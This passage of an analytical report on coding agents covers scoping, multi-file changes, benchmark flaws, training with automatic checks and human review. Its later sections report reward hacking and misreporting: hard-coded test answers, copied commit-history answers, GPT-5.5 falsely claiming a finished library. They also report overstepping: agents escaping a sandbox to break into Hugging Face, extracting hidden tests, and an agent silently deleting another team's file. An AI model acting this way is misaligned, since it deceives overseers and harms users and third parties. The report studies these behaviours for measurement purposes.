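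The agents' behaviour in these experiments fits Yang's account but doesn't prove it. Training to follow instructions is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of its sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none, though both are trained as assistants. Trinh and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training matters. They rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. The model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks.

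### Can a better prompt do the scoping?

Users can get better results by writing more complete requests. In the experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 6% to 75% when it received the complete requirements, though someone has to do the work of writing them.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows how much work that can involve by contrasting a 639-character message, the sort an engineer might send a colleague, with a 6,008-character instruction from SWE-bench Pro. The longer one calls for Google Books as a backup source of book data. It specifies the functions to write, the files they belong in, the fields to fill, and what to do if a search returns two books. Whoever wrote it had made most of the design decisions. If a user must do the same for every job, the agent does the programming, but the user's time and knowledge now limit the work.

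Yang considers two ways around this. A general prompt could tell the agent how to gather the context itself, but some of that context exists only in people's heads, and general advice is less useful than specific advice. Or the agent could learn on the job, as an employee does, but only as fast as the work provides experience. For example, it couldn't learn from releasing a feature until it had released one.

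Liu and colleagues tested the first of these ideas on 64 software and research tasks in which the user does not know all the requirements. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. Most timed-out payments have already gone through, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The user doesn't know this, but the agent can discover it from the logs.

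Each task has five requirements. The researchers tested models with three prompts. The first told the model to treat the request as complete. The second told it to treat the request as evidence of what the user needs and to investigate. The third added all five requirements to the second prompt. The table gives the share of tasks on which an agent's first submission met all five requirements.

| Model | Follow the request literally | Treat the request as evidence | All requirements supplied |
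|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% |

The better prompt helped without extra work for the user, but it closed only a small part of the gap. Telling agents to plan before starting did not raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it, apparently because they often stopped investigating too soon and then followed an incomplete plan. When agents could submit four times and hear from the user about one visible problem after each failure, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 29.7% and Kimi K3 59.4%, though much of that improvement depended on a person noticing the damage.

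The researchers wrote the short requests to cover at most two of the five requirements, and often none, so ordinary requests should reduce agents' performance less than these did. The comparison between prompts is still informative because the tasks were the same each time.

A scaffold can help somewhat more than a prompt. *CONTRA* (2026) describes one that searches widely for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change the program. This scaffold chose better questions than GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when a prompt left the decision to them. But it also relies on a user who knows the answers.

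In the tasks set by Liu and colleagues, agents often failed even though they had access to the information they needed. The researchers reviewed 100 failed runs across all the models they tested. In 25, the agent made up its own rule instead of using the one the project documented. In another 21, the agent ran a check whose output showed the violation but didn't fix it in any of its four submissions.

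## Can agents find what they need across many files?

In May 2025, Douglas named difficulty with changes that span many files as one of the limits of agents. Such changes are routine because programmers keep related pieces of a program in separate files. A large company's code can run to tens of millions of lines, so an agent can't read everything first. It has to search, work out which results matter, and keep its edits consistent.

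### One feature, four files

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. When a book's record is incomplete, Open Library's software looks up the missing details, mainly on Amazon. The task is to add Google Books as a backup source.

The agent first has to find the code that does the lookup, which is in a script called affiliate_server.py. A search for "Amazon" might also turn up pages that only link to the shop. An agent that picks the wrong file could write a working Google Books function that the program never calls.

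Next, the agent has to trace what depends on that script. The script only sets records aside for import, and another file lists the sources that the import process accepts. If the agent doesn't add Google Books to that list, the program will fetch the new records but not import them.

Two more files need matching edits. One merges new details into an existing record and must add the new source to the record's list of sources instead of overwriting it. The other imports books in batches and still queries Amazon directly. If an agent misses this second file, the feature will work for single books but not for batches.

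Finally, the agent has to confirm that nothing else broke, usually by running the project's existing tests. These can show that Amazon lookups still work, but they were written before the new feature, so they may not reveal that the agent forgot the batch script.

### Success falls as changes grow

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI thought the older benchmark SWE-bench Verified had too many small repairs. Of its 500 tasks, 161 need a change of only one or two lines. To build SWE-bench Pro, they searched the histories of 41 projects for changes that came with new or modified tests, and kept only substantial changes across several files. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. Of the 1,865 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 731 are public and 276 come from startups' private code.

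In the first results, from September 2025, GPT-5 led on the public tasks with 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 22.7%. In a later version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 42.7% and GPT-5 with 41.8%. No model reached 20% on the private tasks, which use startups' code. Deng and colleagues attribute this to company software being hard to navigate, but the private tasks may also be harder in other ways, or the models may have seen some of the public code in training.

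In runs with a spending limit of $2 per task, success fell sharply as the number of files rose. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 stayed above 10% on tasks involving ten or more files, compared with 23% and 26% overall, while models with public weights fell almost to zero. The groups with the most files and the most changed lines contained only 20 to 30 tasks each, so a score of 10% there means two or three successes.

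This decline could have causes other than failure to find the files. If an agent always finds the right files and has an independent 80% chance of editing each one correctly, it will complete 41% of four-file changes and 11% of ten-file changes. Larger changes also cost more, so agents were more likely to reach the $2 limit on them.

### What an 80% score means

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. Agentpedia, a website that draws on Anthropic's report, lists 80.0% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The difference hardly matters because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse.

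OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise in scores from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the starting figure is GPT-5's score at medium effort under a $2 limit. The gain is 37 points instead of 57 when measured from Sonnet 4.5's 43.6% in the later results.

The same page, from July 2026, reports an audit of the public tasks. Software flagged 286 as suspicious, and five experienced engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 of the 731 tasks (34%) broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions, while others were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose description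 called for a single space while the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

An independent audit of 100 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. It also found one task that an agent could pass only by reproducing an old bug in the project, which made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of".

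A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests probably account for some of these, and on others the model may have guessed the missing detail or already known the solution. But even if it passed all 249 broken tasks, it also passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%.

That minimum holds only if the model did the work itself. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the answer from the project's commit history, the record of past changes. Memorized solutions seem to be a smaller problem. CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro explained* quotes OpenAI's February finding that leaks into training data were much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and that no model could reproduce a complete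 reference solution word for word.

Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE. People write its tasks from scratch about real projects, so the commit history contains no answer to copy. The solutions take about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. GPT-5.5 still solved 70% of the tasks, a higher share than it solved on SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 solved 58%. The two tests differ in other ways, but the amount of code was evidently not the main source of difficulty for these models.

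### Rebuilding whole programs

Two other benchmarks from 2026 require an agent to rebuild an entire program. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and has no internet access. It has to try different inputs and look at the results to find out what the program does. Its version counts as a full success only if it passes every test.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reproduce 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files. None of the nine models tested in May fully reproduced any program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of programs, so strict scoring is not the main reason for the failures.

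The same model did far better on Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. It rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, narrowly missing the standard for counting as solved. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the first results and that every model still failed on the most complex programs.

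| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode, first results |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| Limits on each attempt | 1,000 steps and six hours | A billion tokens, or more for large programs, and no time limit |
| Score of Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

Visible tests and larger budgets may both have helped, but the programs also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed. The models' low scores on ProgramBench are also partly due to stopping early, since they used little of what the benchmark allowed. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per program, and GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents.

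The models may have seen the original code in training, since most of these programs are open source. Yang and colleagues tested this by requiring a different programming language from the original. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memory may have helped, but memory alone doesn't explain the results.

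Rebuilding a program tests whether an agent can find out how the original behaves, but gives little evidence of whether it can find the right place in somebody else's code. The agent chooses its own layout, and Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put everything in one file with long functions, which avoids having to track changes across files. MirrorCode shows that an agent can write thousands of lines that work together when it has a precise specification and plenty of tests.

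Agents were less successful on *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long tasks in software and related fields. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The leading coding agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of runs, agents tried to exploit the environment or the scoring program instead of doing the work as intended.

### Finding the code and using it

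An agent that fails a multi-file task may have missed a file, or it may have read all the right files and still written the wrong code. Deng and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by having GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and choose one cause. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a solution, it chose "incorrect file" for 4.9% of Opus 4.1's runs and 8.8% of GPT-5's, and "wrong solution" for 50.3% and 39.5%, respectively.

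Sonnet 4 submitted nothing in 298 of its 533 failed runs. In 101 of those it got stuck in a loop, typically rereading files and repeating searches without starting an edit. In another 171 it filled its context window. According to the paper, agents that looped had gathered the information they needed but couldn't turn it into a change, so looping is closer to a failure to use information than a failure to find it.

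These labels probably understate how much trouble agents have finding code. If an agent adds Google Books in three files but overlooks the batch script, a reader could easily label the result a wrong solution. Oracle experiments avoid this problem. The success rates in Li and colleagues' *ORACLE-SWE* also show what share of the failures each clue removed. Without clues, agents failed 76.8% of the time.

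| Clue | What it helps with | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| The places in the code to edit | Locating the fault | 18% |
| The chain of code that runs up to the fault | Tracing the cause | 22% |
| The functions that the fix should use | Writing the edit | 19% |
| Existing tests that must keep passing | Checking for side effects | 8% |
| The tests that reproduce the bug | Knowing what counts as fixed | 57% |

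(The shares add up to more than 100% because different clues can repair the same failure.)

Agents that knew exactly where to edit still failed 63% of the time. Finding the code was therefore an obstacle, but a smaller one than working out what the code had to do.

The experiment didn't give agents a list of everything else that relies on the function being repaired, because the chain of code only leads up to the fault. In the invoice example, the chain would have led the agent to the shared date function but not to the sales report. The existing tests come closest to showing what else relies on the function, and they helped only a little, perhaps because agents can usually find and run those tests themselves. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, so the shares may be different for current ones.

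### When everything fits but the model misses it

A model's accuracy can fall as its input grows, even when all of the input fits in the context window. A longer window lets a scaffold give the model the whole project, but the model may still fail to find what it needs.

One reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. The model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token matters, its score is higher than the rest by s, and the other n − 1 tokens all have the same score. The weight on the token that matters is

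w = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

If s is 12, the weight is 94% with 10,000 tokens, 39% with 256,000 and 14% with a million. Each irrelevant token gets very little weight, but in the two longer cases they take most of it together. Real models combine many such calculations and can learn to separate the scores more widely, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't predict any model's accuracy.

A longer input is also likely to contain more passages that resemble the right one. For example, a large project may have a dozen functions that format dates, each with a slightly different purpose. The model may then attend strongly to the wrong one.

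Sinha and colleagues' adding task gave controlled evidence that length alone can lower accuracy. The largest models' accuracy barely declined, but the record in that task was short compared with the one a coding agent accumulates.

GraphWalks tests much longer inputs. The prompt contains a long list of links between points in a network, and the model has to follow them from a given starting point. Agentpedia gives these scores for two models from 2026 on the part of the test that uses breadth-first search, which means listing the points a certain number of links away:

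| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

For both models, the gap to a perfect score more than doubled. The newer model was more accurate at each length, but its accuracy with a million tokens was lower than the older model's with 256,000. Part of the drop may be due to the bigger network, which can make the search itself harder.

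Following links in a list is fairly similar to tracing which function calls which. But coding agents don't normally load a whole project, and those in Li and colleagues' study read only about eight files per task. An agent that searches first keeps its input short but may never open a file that matters. With a long enough context window, a scaffold can load every file instead, which removes that risk but makes the model more likely to overlook something in the text.

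### What familiarity is worth

People also have to find their way around unfamiliar code, which is probably the main reason METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs. If the two groups were equally skilled, unfamiliarity would account for 80% to 94% of a contractor's time. This is a rough estimate from a small set of repairs in one organization, and the maintainers may have been faster for other reasons, such as already having the right software installed.

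A maintainer knows more than which file to open. In the Open Library case, a maintainer would remember that the import process ignores sources missing from its list, and that the batch script has its own route to Amazon. This may be why pointing an agent to the right location removed only 18% of failures in the oracle experiment, whereas familiarity saved people most of their time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because one study measured success and the other measured hours.

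An agent is usually new to the code when it starts a job, unless its scaffold keeps notes from earlier sessions. The contractors' times also predicted agents' success better than the maintainers' times did, which suggests that having to learn the code is part of what makes a repair difficult for agents too. An agent can read a file in seconds, so learning the code takes it less time than it takes a person, but it can miss any of the things it has to learn.

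### How much of the 2025 claim is left?

Douglas's remark about many files is out of date as a general statement. The average task in SWE-bench Pro involves about four files, and the best model of June 2026 solved at least 70% of the sound tasks, unless it copied some of the answers. Agents also do well on DeepSWE's much larger changes. According to The Decoder, the payments company Stripe says Fable 5 took one day to complete a migration in a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a team more than two months. An agent that could not work across files would not have finished it. However, this is a customer's account of a single success, and a migration is often easier than a new feature of the same size because it repeats a similar edit in many places.

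The benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about the largest changes. Only 20 to 30 of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks involve ten or more files, so an agent could fail all of them and lose at most about four percentage points. A score of 80% is therefore compatible with the same steep decline that Deng and colleagues saw in 2025. The June 2026 scores are overall averages, so we can't tell from them whether the decline has become less steep.

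SWE-bench Pro also gives agents some of the information they would otherwise have to search for. The requirements for the Google Books task name all four files that need changes, including the list of accepted sources and the batch script, so an agent doesn't have to discover either dependency. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the list of function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute this mainly to tests that reject valid solutions with unexpected names, so the drop doesn't show how much having to search lowers scores. A fairer test would keep the description of what the feature must do, leave out the file names, and accept any solution that works.

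## How much depends on feedback from the environment?

Visible tests may be one reason agents rebuilt programs more successfully on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. A few experiments from 2026 are more informative because they keep the tasks the same and change the feedback.

Feedback can help in training, where an automatic check determines which of a model's attempts developers reinforce. It can also help during a job, when error messages and test results let an agent correct its work without any change to the model.

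### How a check trains a model

Suppose a developer trains a model on the invoice repair using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts the repair eight times from the same starting code, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. A program then runs tests on each finished attempt and gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Say two of the eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the two passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the other six slightly less likely. It then does the same with thousands of other tasks. This is the core of a common training method called GRPO. GRPO usually also divides each difference from the average by the spread of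 the rewards.

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, no attempt is above or below it, and the model stays as it was. It makes no difference if one attempt found the right file and another was a single character away from working. Eight successes teach the model nothing either. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

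1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. For a task it never solves, the chance is zero, so the exercise has no effect however many times the developer repeats it.

Douglas told Patel in May 2025 that a model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. A program that plays chess against itself regularly gets a signal, because one side usually wins, but a software agent may fail every time. Language models have an advantage over earlier systems because learning to predict text enables them to solve some tasks before they start learning by trial and error.

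In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked poorly when useful rewards were rare. They trained Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to write software tests, and gave it a high reward only for tests that could tell correct repairs from incorrect ones. Its rewards stayed low and erratic when reinforcement learning started from the original model, but rose steadily when the model had first been trained to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger one. The share of its tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair rose from 22.2% to 39.6% after imitation, and to 62.2% after reinforcement learning.

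Partial credit is another way to get a signal from failed attempts. When Tao and colleagues trained the same model to repair code, a usable repair that failed the chosen test earned 0.1, and one that passed that test but failed others earned 0.2. A fully correct repair earned 1.0, or 1.5 if the model got it right before receiving any feedback. Somebody has to design such a scale, though, and Douglas described a trade-off between paying people to design finer rewards and paying for more computing so the model can keep trying.

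*SWE-RM* (2025) points out that a test also can't distinguish between two attempts with the same result. A clean repair and a clumsy one both get a reward of 1 if they pass. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, training may reinforce a pointless detour along with the edit that fixed the bug.

### Training and feedback on the job

The same study lets us compare the two roles on one set of tasks. Tao and colleagues tested their repair agent on SWE-bench Verified before and after training, with and without feedback from the benchmark's official tests. With feedback, the agent could revise its repair up to five times.

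| Repair agent | No added test | Feedback from official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| After training | 68.3% | 77.6% |

Training added 7.1 points when the agent got no added test during the job. Feedback during the job added 8.2 points to the untrained agent. Together they added 16.4 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. The two kinds of feedback therefore helped this model about equally, although longer training might have changed that balance.

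The agents in the left column could still run code and write their own checks. Unlike those checks, the official tests decide the final score, and their output shows what a correct repair must do. Li and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a reproduction test came from the clearer requirement, so some of the 8.2 points are probably due to scoping.

Test quality mattered somewhat less during training than in later use. Tao and colleagues trained one repair agent with official tests and another with model-written tests. When both agents received the same model-written tests after training, the first solved 72.6% of the tasks and the second 70.9%.

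### Running code without knowing the right answer

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents gain from being able to run code. They gave three agents the same 200 bugs from two versions of SWE-bench under five conditions, ranging from unlimited use of tests to a ban, for a total of 3,000 runs. They enforced the ban by leaving out the software each project needed to run, but the agents could still read files and search the project.

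The ban made little difference to the two commercial agents:

| Agent | Set of bugs | Running code banned | Running code allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average gap was 1.25 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite the ban, so the researchers repeated one of its sets with the commands blocked. Claude Code then solved 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% when it was free to run code. Across all three agents, running code turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. It also more than doubled Claude Code's token use.

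The agents in Lin and colleagues' study had to choose their own tests, which may explain why the results seem to contradict the large gains from official tests. On bugs that Claude Code failed to fix both with and without running code, its tests had passed at least once in 81% of the cases where it ran any after editing. For Codex, the figure was 100%. An agent that misreads a bug report is likely to repeat the mistake in its test. A passing test then shows that the code does what the agent intended, which may differ from what the user wanted.

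With 100 bugs in each set, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The bugs also come from well-known projects, and the commercial agents made only one edit more than half the time. Running code matters more for other work, such as the request to speed up the shop's export, where the agent has to time the program to find the slow part. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to bug fixing of this kind.

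Tao and colleagues tried to make an agent's own tests more useful by having a separate session write them. The testing agent saw the bug report and the faulty code but not the attempted repair. The scaffold kept a test only if it failed on the faulty code, and the repair agent could not change the test. In one case, a repair to the web framework Django checked a setting's type except when the setting was an empty list. The test caught this, and the agent corrected the condition.

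| Repair agent | Benchmark | No added test | Tests written by the same model | Official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests removed 23% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified but only 2% on SWE-bench Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench Pro tasks require more separate behaviours than one added set of tests is likely to cover. The median SWE-bench Pro task has three official tests that the repair must turn from failing to passing, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. Official feedback may also have raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by revealing details that some task instructions leave out.

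Qwen performed worse when it used its own tests. A bad test can reject a correct repair and lead the agent to replace it with an incorrect one. Only 22% of Qwen's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When Qwen received GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, it solved 65.3% of the tasks. The repair agent and the tasks were the same, so the result is good evidence that the accuracy of feedback determines whether it helps.

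### Letting the agent see its score

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied a larger job. They gave agents a working data table for websites, built with the React toolkit, and asked them to rebuild it in Angular, another toolkit. The new version had to be a reusable library, a set of parts that other programmers could put into their own websites. The researchers scored it with 222 tests that operated the table in a browser.

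In six runs, the agents didn't know about these tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see the name and result of each, but not its code. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent never used them and scored 161. The table shows the other runs.

| Model | Tests passed when hidden | Tests passed when the agent used them | Runs with tests where part of the library was missing or unused |
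|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 221–222 | 5 of 5 |

Without the tests, the agents still checked their work, but they used small tests of separate pieces of code, which missed how the table behaved when clicked. In one run, the agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its existing tests were enough. With outside feedback, the agents corrected errors they had not found themselves.

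The near-perfect scores overstated what the libraries could do. The tests ran on a demonstration page, and the agents often wrote features such as sorting into that page instead of the library. In one run, GPT-5.5 delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, then reported that it had implemented the requested features and passed all the tests. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling the column-resizing code in two of the libraries. The GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 resizing tests because its demonstration page handled the resizing, while a Claude version that used its library failed 12 of them.

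In four of Claude's six runs with the tests, the library worked as intended and passed every test, so the feedback produced a real gain of 33 to 57 tests over its runs without them. Even these libraries lacked the packaging file and self-written tests that Claude had supplied when the official tests were hidden. The instructions required reusable parts in every run, and half the runs with tests also included a warning to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Neither of Claude's two faulty runs included this warning, but GPT-5.5 ignored the library in both of the runs where it received the warning and used the tests.

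### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect check. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean in enough detail for a program to verify every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the theorem they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

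The longest work of this kind is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, and by then they had sent each other 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, a single agent would need about 100 years to do the same amount of work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

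This is strong evidence that agents can keep a very long and difficult project on course, but weaker evidence that exact checking was the reason. OpenAI says the translation into Lean came after the search, when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on it, and doesn't mention Lean guiding the agents before then. During the search, the agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and respond to each other's work. Mathematical arguments are also easier to check by reasoning alone than a guess about which export a shop's owner means. The agents may therefore have had a good deal of feedback without any formal checker.

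The problem also had almost none of the other difficulties that Douglas described. The Clay Mathematics Institute had published exact statements of what would count as a solution. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, two of which called for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a proof that they can break down. The agents had to discover new mathematics, but they didn't have to find out how a particular company's software worked or what an unclear request meant.

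People also helped set the direction. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the strategy of building a breakdown from an infinite series of simpler flows, and Quanta Magazine reports that the solution relied heavily on their work. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. When about 100 of their agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. To measure how much checking contributed, OpenAI would have to test similar agents on the same problems, with and without a way to verify their steps.

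### Passing the check without doing the task

Most checks are much less complete than a proof checker, so an agent can reward hack by passing the check without doing the task. Suppose one of the eight attempts at the invoice repair fixes the date properly, and two others hard-code the dates the tests expect. All three receive a reward of 1. Training then makes both the repair and the shortcut more likely, but it reinforces twice as many examples of the shortcut.

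Harder tasks can make this worse. If the model can't yet do a task properly, a shortcut may be the only attempt that gets any reward, so the shortcut is all the model learns from that task. A developer can add more tests, but a program usually can't test everything a user cares about.

An agent can also tailor its work to a test during a job, without any further training. In a task from *AgentSWE* (2026), Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases, and it could test its work on two example cases. It delivered a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from those two cases and ran queries written for them. The script never called the language model that was supposed to answer the questions. Over ten rounds, the score on the examples rose from 38 to 99.

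Ma and colleagues don't count the missing libraries in their experiment as reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents didn't exploit a flaw in them. But the result for the user is similar, since in both cases the score went up while the agent left out something the user asked for.

Some shortcuts go well beyond the task. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes this case and cites an Anthropic study from August. The study found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

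### An 11-hour horizon or a 270-hour one

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what agents can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

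The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks.

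The problem predates this model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on review. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of such rates in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every version of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

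The results varied widely between models. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA, and the others come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
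| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on training with automatic checks, and their newest models seldom cheat in these scenarios, so such training evidently doesn't have to cause frequent cheating. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and somewhat different definitions of cheating, so their results don't establish that OpenAI fixed the problem between GPT-5.6 Sol in June and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, while METR's longest tasks take people days and may make an agent more likely to cheat. If the newest models cheat as rarely on those longer tasks, the choice of how to score cheating should affect their time horizons much less than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

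## How good is the work when people judge it?

The browser tests in the data-table experiment were accurate, but researchers found the missing libraries only when they looked at the code itself. Most benchmarks are scored automatically by a program that runs fixed tests and returns a pass or a fail. In human review, a person reads the work and decides whether it is good enough to use.

Tests rarely cover readability, documentation, fit with the rest of a project or the choice of problem. A test of the invoice repair can confirm that a customer in Auckland gets the right date. But a reviewer might notice that the agent wrote its own time-zone conversion when the project already had one, gave it a misleading name, and did not update the page that explains invoices. The reviewer might also decide the agent had solved the wrong problem, because receipts and delivery notes have the same error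 and the shop ought to store each customer's time zone.

Automatic scoring can also be too harsh, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Pro. But it gives the same result each time and costs almost nothing, while human reviewers are expensive and often disagree.

### Fifteen changes, none ready to use

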